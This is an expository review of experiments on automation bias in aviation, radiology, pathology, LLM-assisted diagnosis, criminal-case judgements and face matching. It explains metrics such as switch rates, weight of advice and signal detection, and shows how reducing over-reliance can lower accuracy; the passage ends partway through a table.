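# Whether AI systems that critique human decisions reduce automation bias

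## What is automation bias, and how large is it when the AI speaks first?

Automation bias occurs when people make errors because they rely on an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for themselves. Psychologists first described it in aircraft cockpits, and researchers have since found it among radiologists, pathologists and other people who make decisions with a computer's advice. That advice usually appears before the person has formed a view. One proposed remedy is to have the person decide first and an AI system then review the decision.

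To judge the remedy, we need to know both whether people follow wrong AI output less often and whether their final decisions improve, because either can happen without the other. A doctor who ignores the computer altogether shows no automation bias, but she also misses its correct suggestions.

### What counts as automation bias

The usual definition of automation bias comes from research on pilots by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues in the 1990s. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts that it covers two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated output that is wrong, for instance when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist recommends it. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, for instance when an aircraft on autopilot drifts from its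 planned altitude, no alert sounds, and the pilot does nothing even though the altimeter reading does not match the flight plan.

In both examples, the cockpit contained evidence that the machine was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues make such evidence part of the definition, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction with nothing available to contradict it has made an error, but not a biased one. They would also exclude errors by an operator whose workload was so unreasonable that checking was impossible. Experiments seldom separate biased errors from other errors this finely, and doing so at all would be hard in a hospital, where time pressure is normal.

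Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong. It is slightly broader than automation bias because it includes people who check the evidence carefully but misread it and agree with a wrong answer. Under-reliance is rejecting the AI when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. It may have been common in a trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers who ran the trial proposed that physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or had prompted the model badly, but they tested neither explanation.

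The literature does not always distinguish automation bias from complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. An operator who should check a display every ten minutes but does so once an hour is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. Automation bias concerns the decision and is visible only when someone makes an error, which can happen even if they were paying attention throughout.

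That last possibility underlies the distinction Jovchevski and colleagues draw between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, the user follows the automated cue, or its absence, without checking readily available contrary evidence. This is close to complacency, and they regard it as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, the user has seen the contrary evidence but defers to the system anyway, because she gives its output more authority than what she can see for herself.

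Researchers disagree about the cause of automation bias, and the disagreement roughly matches its two forms. Some think people follow automated cues to save mental effort, while others think people trust the machine more than its record warrants. Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who favoured the first explanation, reported in 2000 that believing computers to be better decision-makers was only weakly related to commission errors. In earlier work by the same group, such beliefs had strongly predicted whether people complied with a recommendation that the available information contradicted. The group attributed the difference to how hard it was to check the evidence. They thought beliefs about the computer mattered a lot when the evidence was easy to see, but attention and effort mattered more when people had to look for it.

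### One scan, four arrangements

The remedies compared in the literature differ in what the person sees and when. The same example can illustrate each of them. A radiologist is reading a mammogram that shows a small irregular mass, which is a cancer. The radiologist must grade it on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, where category 2 means benign and category 4 means suspicious. The AI system wrongly rates the mass as category 2.

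When the advice comes first, she sees the system's "2" before she examines the mass. If she then enters a 2, she makes a commission error. If the system instead only marks suspicious regions and has marked none, overlooking the mass is an omission error.

When AI gives a second opinion, a radiologist first reads the image alone and enters a rating of 4. The system then shows its rating of 2, and she can keep her answer or change it. The switch rate is the share of such disagreements in which people change their answer to the AI's, and researchers need to count it separately for right and wrong AI answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* used this arrangement with ten radiology residents, who read mammograms with the AI output hidden and then reassessed them with it visible.

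In a critique, she again commits to her grade of 4, perhaps with a reason ("irregular margin"), and the system comments on the grade or the reason. It might point out that a scan from two years ago shows a mass of the same size in the same place. It doesn't have to give its own grade. The comment can be as wrong as a grade can. For example, the older scan may show a different lesion, and she has to notice that.

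A safety-net alert is a critique that appears only when the AI judges that the decision may be wrong. Here the faulty system would flag her correct 4. But if she had misjudged the mass herself and entered a 2, the system's assessment would match hers, no alert would appear, and she would move on to the next patient. If she took the absence of an alert as confirmation instead of checking, she would again make an omission error, in a workflow designed to prevent it.

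Making the radiologist answer first should help most against weak automation bias, because she has to look at the image before she sees the computer's answer. It is less clear why this should help against strong automation bias. A radiologist who believes that the computer sees better than she does can examine the mass carefully, enter a 4, and change it as soon as she sees the computer's 2.

### The first experiments, in aviation

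In the best-known early study, from 1992, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots in a flight simulator an engine fire and a checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. The cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. According to a later account by Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots with an automated version of the checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. Since some pilots made the error without automation, bad advice and a stressful situation account for part of the 75%. The automated format added about 50 percentage points.

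Seven years later, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants carry out a simulated flight task, either alone or with a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was highly but not perfectly reliable. People who worked alone did better on the monitoring task. Those with the computer missed events that it failed to announce (omission errors) and took wrong actions that it recommended (commission errors), despite their training and contrary readings from other instruments that were fully accurate. The experiment raised the possibility that a good but imperfect aid can leave its user worse off than no aid.

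In a further study in 1998, Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. The medical experiments described below mostly suggest the opposite, that novices are more easily misled. But those experiments largely concern wrong suggestions, and we have no strong reason to expect the same people to be vulnerable to both wrong and missing suggestions.

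### Wrong suggestions in radiology

The largest effects in the medical literature come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned BI-RADS categories while seeing a suggested category for each image. The experimenters chose the suggestions themselves but presented them as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

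Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the eleven inexperienced readers averaged five months of mammography experience and the eleven moderately experienced readers averaged 13 months, so even the second group was still fairly new to mammography. The estimate for very experienced readers is based on only five people, who averaged almost eleven years.

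Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. It seems to have helped most when the suggested category was too high. In those cases, the study's bias score averaged 4.0 among the inexperienced, 2.4 among the moderately experienced and 1.2 among the very experienced. Inexperienced readers also rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own BI-RADS skills at a median of two. Novices may be right to think that the machine is usually better, in which case following it would be sensible. This is a problem for any remedy that simply tells people to trust themselves more.

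The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The study cannot separate the two because it had no condition in which radiologists read without suggestions, a limitation its authors acknowledged. If, for illustration, inexperienced readers would have scored 60% on all these images unaided, the correct suggestions would have added about 20 points and the wrong ones removed about 40.

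Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez points out is far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong. No patient's treatment depended on the readings, either. If the two accuracy figures held whatever the error rate, inexperienced readers would be right about 62% of the time with a system that is wrong in 30% of cases, and about 77% of the time with one that is wrong in 5%. The figures would probably change, though, because readers who see an error every few images may become suspicious, while those who see one a month may stop looking for errors. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can badly mislead radiologists, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in a screening clinic.

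A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes the unaided comparison that the mammography experiment lacks. Nine readers assessed 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain twice, once conventionally and once with AI. The AI marked some harmless variations in anatomy as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 of 30 without it and 14 of 30 with it, and very experienced readers in 19 of 30 both times.

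Each reader is compared with their own baseline, so the 40-point fall among inexperienced readers measures harm more directly than anything in the mammography study. But the samples are tiny, so the absence of any change among the veterans should carry little weight by itself, particularly since the five veterans in the study by Dratsch and colleagues did badly when the suggestion was wrong.

### When the system flags nothing

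Omission errors have had less attention in medicine. The clearest recent example is an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that on the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also fixated less often and for a shorter time on these cases.

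That detail helps to distinguish the weak form of the bias from the strong one. The readers seem to have missed the cancers at least partly because they looked less, as expected under weak automation bias. Under the strong form, readers would be expected to study the tumour at full length and then dismiss it. These results need caution because the study had ten readers and the researchers deliberately enriched the test set with cases the AI got wrong.

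The same review contains the strongest evidence that AI assistance can be worthwhile despite automation bias. MASAI, a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 participants, compared AI-supported reading of screening mammograms with the standard practice of two human readers. The AI-supported arm detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with 44% less reading work, compared with 5.0 in the standard arm. The result doesn't show that the radiologists were free of automation bias, and they may well have missed some cancers that the software also missed. But the system caught enough others to raise the total, so a study of wrong advice alone cannot show whether an aid does more harm than good.

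Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. This suggests that part of what researchers call automation bias is a general habit of taking advice when unsure, and a remedy aimed only at attitudes to computers would not address that part.

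### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

The experiments so far used planted or selected errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead used the errors that a working AI model made on its own. The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. These estimates matter because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Each participant did the task alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated it with the AI's prediction displayed. The first round provided a baseline, and the second was advice first because participants saw the prediction alongside the image and did not have their earlier estimate in front of them.

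The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common type of DNA sequencing, as the true value. In 38 of 560 assisted readings, or about 7%, a pathologist who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate when the AI was also wrong. In another 29 readings, a pathologist corrected an earlier mistake when the AI was right.

These counts seem to conflict with the study's main finding on performance, that the AI helped. When the AI was present, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure. Both results can be true because estimates moved closer to the right value on average, while among the answers that crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, slightly more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Readers could therefore judge the AI differently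 depending on whether they care about the estimate or the decision to order the test.

The 7% figure also looks smaller than it should next to the mammography results because it is a share of all assisted readings, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If, hypothetically, the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of the readings, the 38 errors would be 27% of the readings in which it could do harm. Rosbach and colleagues compare their rate with an earlier review of clinical studies, in which people gave up correct answers for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. They also cite a pooled estimate that erroneous decision support raises the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. That estimate is a relative increase, so it can't be compared with the other two rates without knowing how often clinicians err unaided.

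On the other hand, the AI may not have caused all 38 cases. Pathologists who estimate the same patch twice will give different numbers. Someone who first estimates 27% and later 23% has crossed the threshold, perhaps without any influence from the AI. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how many such crossings to expect by chance.

The study also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. The researchers modelled each assisted estimate as a mixture of the pathologist's own earlier estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's prediction, with a weight of 0.44. The pathologists, most of whom had more than 15 years of practice, thus weighted the prediction nearly as heavily as their own estimate. This need not be a mistake, since averaging two independent estimates often reduces error,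 and the improvement in accuracy suggests that it did here. But it is worrying that poor predictions still influenced the pathologists, though less strongly.

Participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 of 280 readings going from right to wrong in each condition. But the final estimates in those cases were further from the true value with the countdown, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Participants also gave the AI's prediction more weight under time pressure, 0.48 compared with 0.41. The researchers did not test the difference in error size statistically because there were so few cases, and a countdown is a rather artificial substitute for a long list of waiting samples. The increase in reliance is the firmer result because it is based on all the readings.

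Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI somewhat less. Those who were more confident during the assisted round relied on it more. A pathologist who feels sure after seeing the AI's prediction may be sure partly because of it, so that confidence is poor evidence that the answer is correct.

### Language models and trained physicians

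AI tools may give a radiologist a category or a pathologist a percentage, but a language model gives an argument in fluent prose, and checking that argument can take nearly as much work as making the diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether physicians who had learned about the weaknesses of language models would still follow their incorrect advice. All 44 participants, recruited from medical institutions in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

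The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22 and gave each physician six written cases and 75 minutes. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered diagnostic recommendations. The other group could consult recommendations with deliberate errors, which the researchers had inserted for three of the six cases. Consulting the advice was optional, and all the physicians could use conventional reference sources throughout. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments graded the answers for the quality of the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

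The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed-advice group saw errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the main score by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared, twice the average difference. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

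The trial found a substantial effect even though every participant had received 20 hours of training. The training may still have helped, because an untrained group might have done worse. Like the mammography experiment, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so the 14 points measure the difference between getting good and bad advice, and the trial does not show how either group would have done alone. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes of this kind. Physicians would then see wrong recommendations less often, but they would not necessarily respond differently to the ones they saw, which is what the trial tested by planting errors.

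The order of work was also less controlled here than in the image-reading studies. Physicians could open the recommendation before reading the case closely or after settling on a diagnosis, and the reported averages combine both approaches. The trial therefore measures the harm from wrong advice under voluntary use, but the results don't show whether physicians who made up their own minds first were harder to mislead.

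## How can one tell whether automation bias has fallen?

When a radiologist and an AI system both grade a mass as benign, she may have copied the system's grade or reached the same view by examining the mass herself. Researchers can't tell which from her answer, so they concentrate on disagreements, which they usually study with the second-opinion arrangement.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed sorting cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's into four outcomes. If the person was right and the AI is wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. If the person was wrong and the AI is right, changing the answer is correct AI reliance and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance, also called under-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme and excludes all cases where the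 person and the AI agreed from the start.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used an older method of measuring over-reliance. This method counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had given the same answer before seeing the advice. With this method, a harder set of cases can appear to produce more automation bias just because people make more mistakes of their own.

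When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the AI. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the AI estimates 20%, and she revises her estimate to 26%. The weight she gave the AI's advice is (26 − 30) / (20 − 30), or 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. If she and the AI had both started at 20%, the formula would divide by zero, so here too we learn nothing from agreement.

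The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. Ten pathologists average 0.4 if each moves 40% of the way to the AI's number, or if four adopt it and six ignore it. The weight also doesn't show whether moving was wise. The revision from 30% to 26% is an improvement if the true figure is 20% and a mistake if it is 40%. As with the switch rate, researchers have to count good and bad advice separately.

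### From switch rates to accuracy

On a task with two possible answers, the switch rates determine how often the final decision is right:

Final accuracy = P(both right) + P(human right, AI wrong) × (1 − switch rate when AI wrong) + P(human wrong, AI right) × (switch rate when AI right)

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula but simplifies it by assuming that the person and the AI make errors independently, so the probability that both are right is the product of their accuracies. In practice, the same blurred image may mislead both. The formula also assumes that people never abandon an answer that the AI shares.

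If a person is right 75% of the time, an AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right in 63.75% of cases (0.75 × 0.85). Only the person is right in 11.25% (0.75 × 0.15), only the AI in 21.25% (0.25 × 0.85), and neither in 3.75%. If the person switches to the AI's answer in 50% of the cases where only the AI is right and 30% of the cases where only the person is right, final accuracy is 82.25% (63.75 + 11.25 × 0.7 + 21.25 × 0.5).

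Suppose a new interface makes people warier and halves both switch rates, to 25% and 15%. Over-reliance halves too, but accuracy falls to 78.6%.

| Share of all decisions | Switch rates 50% and 30% | Switch rates 25% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right from the start | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Correct self-reliance | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Correct AI reliance | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Over-reliance | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Under-reliance | 10.6% | 15.9% |
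| Both wrong from the start | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| **Final accuracy** | **82.3%** | **78.6%** |

The warier people avoid 1.7 errors per 100 decisions but fail to correct 5.3 others. Researchers who measured only over-reliance would think the interface had worked. Raees and Papangelis consider this mistake a real risk, because the researchers whose experiments they reviewed paid more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance.

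In this example, accuracy rises by 0.11 points for each point cut from the switch rate for wrong answers and falls by 0.21 points for each point cut from the rate for right answers. The interface would therefore have to cut the first rate by almost twice as many points as the second just to keep accuracy unchanged. If it halved the rate for wrong answers and left the rate for right answers at 50%, accuracy would rise to 83.9%. A design that makes people follow a better-performing AI less often can improve their decisions only if it widens the gap between the two rates enough.

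Accuracy can also rise without any change in the gap between the switch rates. Switch rates of 60% and 40% give 83.25% accuracy, one percentage point more than the original 50% and 30%, because the AI is right more often than the person. Someone who always switched would match the AI's 85% accuracy but would have the worst possible over-reliance. The case for keeping a human decision-maker depends on exceeding that 85%. A person who switched whenever the AI was right and never when it was wrong would reach 96.25%.

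### Less reliance and better discrimination

How often people follow an AI is a poor measure of how well they choose when to follow it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right in two out of three cases and people who follow it in two out of three. These people are always right if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but right only a third of the time if they override it only when it is right.

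Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, to separate discrimination from response bias. Discrimination, written d′, is z(switch rate when AI right) − z(switch rate when AI wrong), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Response bias is a person's reluctance to accept advice, whether right or wrong.

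In the worked example, switch rates of 50% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones give a d′ of 0.52, and rates of 60% and 40% give 0.51. The people with the higher rates are more willing to switch but no better at spotting errors. Halving the first pair of rates, to 25% and 15%, lowers d′ to 0.36, so those people have become more reluctant to switch and somewhat worse at telling good advice from bad. If they had only become more reluctant, a 15% switch rate for wrong answers would have gone with about 30% for right ones, and accuracy would still have fallen, to 79.8%.

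Across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos, Berger and colleagues estimate that people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad, but not very well. The most helpful change varied by task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people would have gained by following it more, even without getting better at telling when it was right. In judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their willingness to take advice was already close to neutral, so they needed to get better at telling good advice from bad.

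The same researchers compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right and 53% when it was wrong. More of the AI's wrong answers became final decisions than under ordinary advice, yet accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher. The researchers calculated these results by pairing answers that people had already given, and the procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Still, final decisions can become more accurate overall even when more of them repeat the AI's mistakes.

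*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method. It compares real participants with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same share of the AI's answers but picks the best ones to accept. The difference in score is the participants' discrimination loss. The participants' reliance loss is the amount the ideal decision-maker could still gain by accepting more or fewer answers. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law-school admission test and found that participants accepted the AI's answers too often, but that this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong answers. Part of that loss is unavoidable because no real person could match the ideal, but the result suggests that only making those participants more sceptical would have helped little.

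Scepticism can even be harmful, as an experiment by von Felten and colleagues shows. Forty-six lay participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and then saw advice from an AI model. One model had learned from balanced data and the other from data with far too many dengue cases. When participants were right and the advice was wrong, they switched to the wrong advice in 42% of cases with the balanced model and 25% with the unbalanced one. When they were wrong and the advice was right, they corrected their answer in 55% of cases with the balanced model and only 12% with the unbalanced one. Measuring only the first rate would make this look like a large fall in automation bias, even though participants followed the unbalanced model more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Half of the advice from both models was wrong by design, which may have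 made participants unusually suspicious.

Attempts to change how much people rely on AI can produce the same trade-off. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations had the reverse effect. People accepted more correct advice but kept fewer of their own correct answers.

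To claim that a design helps people tell right advice from wrong, researchers need to show that it affects responses to the two differently. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tests this for written explanations. Adding them raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on whether people followed advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. These gains are therefore not evidence that people became better at recognising errors.

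The AI can help widen the gap if it expresses more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. According to the mathematical analysis in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people can do better with a less accurate AI whose confidence is informative than with a more accurate one whose confidence is not.

### Measuring reliance without a first answer

These calculations require a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. There is no such record when the advice comes first, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Researchers then need a control group that works on the same cases without AI, or they need to test the same people unaided on another occasion.

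Researchers can estimate switch rates indirectly by using a control group. Suppose that unaided people are right in 75% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and that people who see its advice are right in 52.5% of them. If nobody in the second group corrected an error after seeing wrong advice, the advice changed 30% of the answers that would have been right to wrong ones. The same calculation gives 63% for the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study, who went from 19 correct readings to 7. These rates are group averages, so they don't show which individual decisions the AI changed.

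*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) shows why it is worth including a group that works without AI. People with access to AI advice answered correctly roughly 17 percentage points less often than people without it, but their confidence was more than 35 points higher on a 100-point scale. Without the unaided group for comparison, the confident answers might have looked like a benefit of the advice.

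Asking everyone for a first answer may change their behaviour, although it seems simpler. They may examine the case more carefully, or become attached to their answer and defend it. Adding the question to an advice-first system also turns it into a second-opinion system, so the measurement becomes part of the proposed remedy. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer, so much of the evidence on switching comes from an arrangement that differs from the usual one in hospitals. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments.

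There is little evidence on how much the question matters. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately and others made their own first, and the researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Accuracy could be equal even if switch rates differed, because the effects of fewer harmful switches and fewer helpful ones can cancel out. A fairer test would randomly assign people to work without AI, to see its advice first, or to answer before seeing the advice. It would then compare final accuracy, which can be measured in all three groups, separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong.

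Critiques are harder to score because the AI may not give an answer that the user could switch to. It might correctly tell a radiologist that a mass has not grown in two years but draw the wrong conclusion, and the radiologist might accept the fact and reject the conclusion. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the usual measures fail for such partly correct text, and for conversations where influence builds up over several exchanges. They suggest alternatives, including experiments with planted errors and records of whether users check what they read. To test critiques, researchers could plant sound and mistaken comments and count how often each kind leads to a better or worse decision.

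### Alerts and silence

The value of safety-net alerts depends on how often people are wrong to begin with. Suppose experts make 1,000 decisions, of which 5% are wrong, and the AI flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 40 of the 50 errors and 95 of the 950 sound decisions, so only about 30% of its 135 alerts are justified.

The fewer wrong decisions experts make, the larger the share of alerts that are false alarms. If 1% of the decisions were wrong, about 7% of the alerts would be justified. Von Felten and colleagues give the same 7% figure for breast screening with a test of this accuracy when 1% of the women have cancer.

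An expert who dismissed 70% of the alerts in the first example could be responding perfectly, so a high override rate, which is common with clinical alerts, does not by itself show under-reliance. However, accepting one in ten of the unjustified alerts would turn nine or ten sound decisions into wrong ones, cancelling about a quarter of the benefit from correcting all 40 flagged errors.

The AI does not flag the other 865 decisions, and ten of them are wrong. The lack of a flag is thus a fairly good sign, since it lowers the chance of an error from 5% to 1.2%. The danger is that the experts stop checking decisions because the AI hasn't flagged them. Suppose that before they had the AI, they rechecked their decisions and caught 40% of their errors, leaving 30 of the 50. If they now correct every flagged error and still recheck the unflagged decisions, six errors remain. If they stop rechecking,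 ten remain, and the extra four are omission errors. Ten is still fewer than the 30 that remained without the AI. But if the AI flagged only 30% of errors and the experts stopped rechecking, 35 would remain, five more than without the AI.

The four-outcome scheme cannot detect these omission errors because when the AI does not flag an expert's mistake, the scheme counts the case as an agreement and leaves it out. To find them, researchers have to compare the unflagged cases with the same cases in a control group, whose members have the same opportunity to recheck their work but know that no system is checking for mistakes.

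## Do people decide better when they answer first and see the AI's answer afterwards?

In experiments, people who answer before seeing the AI's answer have not consistently made better final decisions than people who see it first. Answering first means they form at least one judgement that the AI has not influenced, but they often give up a correct answer once the AI contradicts it, and those who stick to their first answers also stick to some of their mistakes.

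### Simulated criminal cases

Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. An official sees the system's estimate and then confirms or changes it, without first recording her own judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments that tested whether people would decide better if they made their own judgement first.

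In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain each read three criminal cases with seven witness statements that pointed to either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The advice-first group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a judgement after the rating had left the screen. The second-opinion group gave a judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it.

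In the third case, 66.2% of the second-opinion group judged correctly before seeing the wrong rating, while 36.8% of the advice-first group judged correctly after seeing it. This gap is the main basis for the researchers' conclusion that wrong support does more damage when it comes first. But because only the advice-first group had seen the rating at that point, the gap measures the damage from bad advice, and we can't tell from it which order leads to better final decisions.

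Answering first had lost most of its protective effect by the time people made their final decision. When the second-opinion group saw the rating, the share who were correct fell to 43.2%. In the advice-first group, 34.2% were correct at the equivalent step, with the rating on the screen, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Only ten of the 74 people in the second-opinion group and 15 of the 76 in the advice-first group simply adopted the wrong rating. Most of those who went wrong chose a "medium" probability of guilt, so the contradiction seems to have made them unsure without fully persuading them. Giving a medium rating to someone the evidence clears would still be a serious error.

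Correct ratings improved accuracy about as much as the wrong one reduced it. In the advice-first group, 63.2% judged both of the first two cases correctly after seeing the ratings, compared with 35.1% of the second-opinion group before seeing them. This benefit did not reappear in the second experiment, which had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100.

The harm from wrong ratings reappeared. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI rated guilt as likely, people who had already seen the rating put the probability of guilt at 28.2 on average, and people who had not seen it put it at 18.1. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI disagreed, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8 respectively. Once both groups had seen the ratings, however, nearly equal shares were correct in all three cases that the AI got wrong (29.5% of the advice-first group and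 31.3% of the second-opinion group). For decisions made with the rating on the screen, the researchers analysed only the cases that the AI got wrong, so their results don't show which order was more accurate overall.

Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen with a more encouraging result. Participants estimated the probability that defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Those who made a prediction and then updated it after seeing the algorithm's were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's prediction first or not at all. The difference between the tasks may explain the different results. A case file can't show for certain what a defendant will do, so moving partway towards a second estimate will often improve a person's prediction. In the criminal cases of Agudo and colleagues, the witness statements already contained the answer,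 so a person who had read them correctly could only become less accurate by moving towards a wrong rating.

### Prescriptions that doctors changed

Professionals also abandon right answers after seeing wrong advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in *Automation bias*, asked 26 British general practitioners to prescribe for 20 hypothetical patients. After each prescription, the doctors saw simulated computer advice, which was wrong for six of the patients, and could change their minds.

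The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. They changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. The 5.2%, like the 7% in the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, is a share of all cases. If all the harmful changes followed wrong advice, they occurred in about 17% of the cases with wrong advice. The switch rate would be higher still, because it excludes cases the doctors had already got wrong on their own.

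The experiment shows that answering first doesn't always prevent commission errors, even among trained doctors making familiar decisions. It had no advice-first group, so it doesn't show whether answering first reduced the number of harmful changes.

### Matching faces

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, much as a border guard compares a traveller with a passport. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right about 92.5% of the pairs.

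One of the experiments tested an arrangement close to a safety-net alert, in which people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Each of the 86 participants judged 40 pairs of photographs this way, 40 with the AI's answer shown from the start, and 40 without AI. Final accuracy was 93.2% when people answered first and 92.3% when they saw the AI's answer from the start. That difference was not significant, but people were significantly more accurate with either arrangement than without AI.

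The researchers report that answering first reduced over-reliance from 2.1% of decisions to 0.9%, and under-reliance from 5.6% to 4.0%. The two over-reliance figures count different things, however. The 2.1% comes from the older method that Raees and Papangelis described, which includes errors that people would have made anyway, while the 0.9% covers only switches from a correct answer. The published percentages allow a fairer comparison, which covers every error:

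| Final errors | AI's answer visible from the start | Answer first, AI's answer only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
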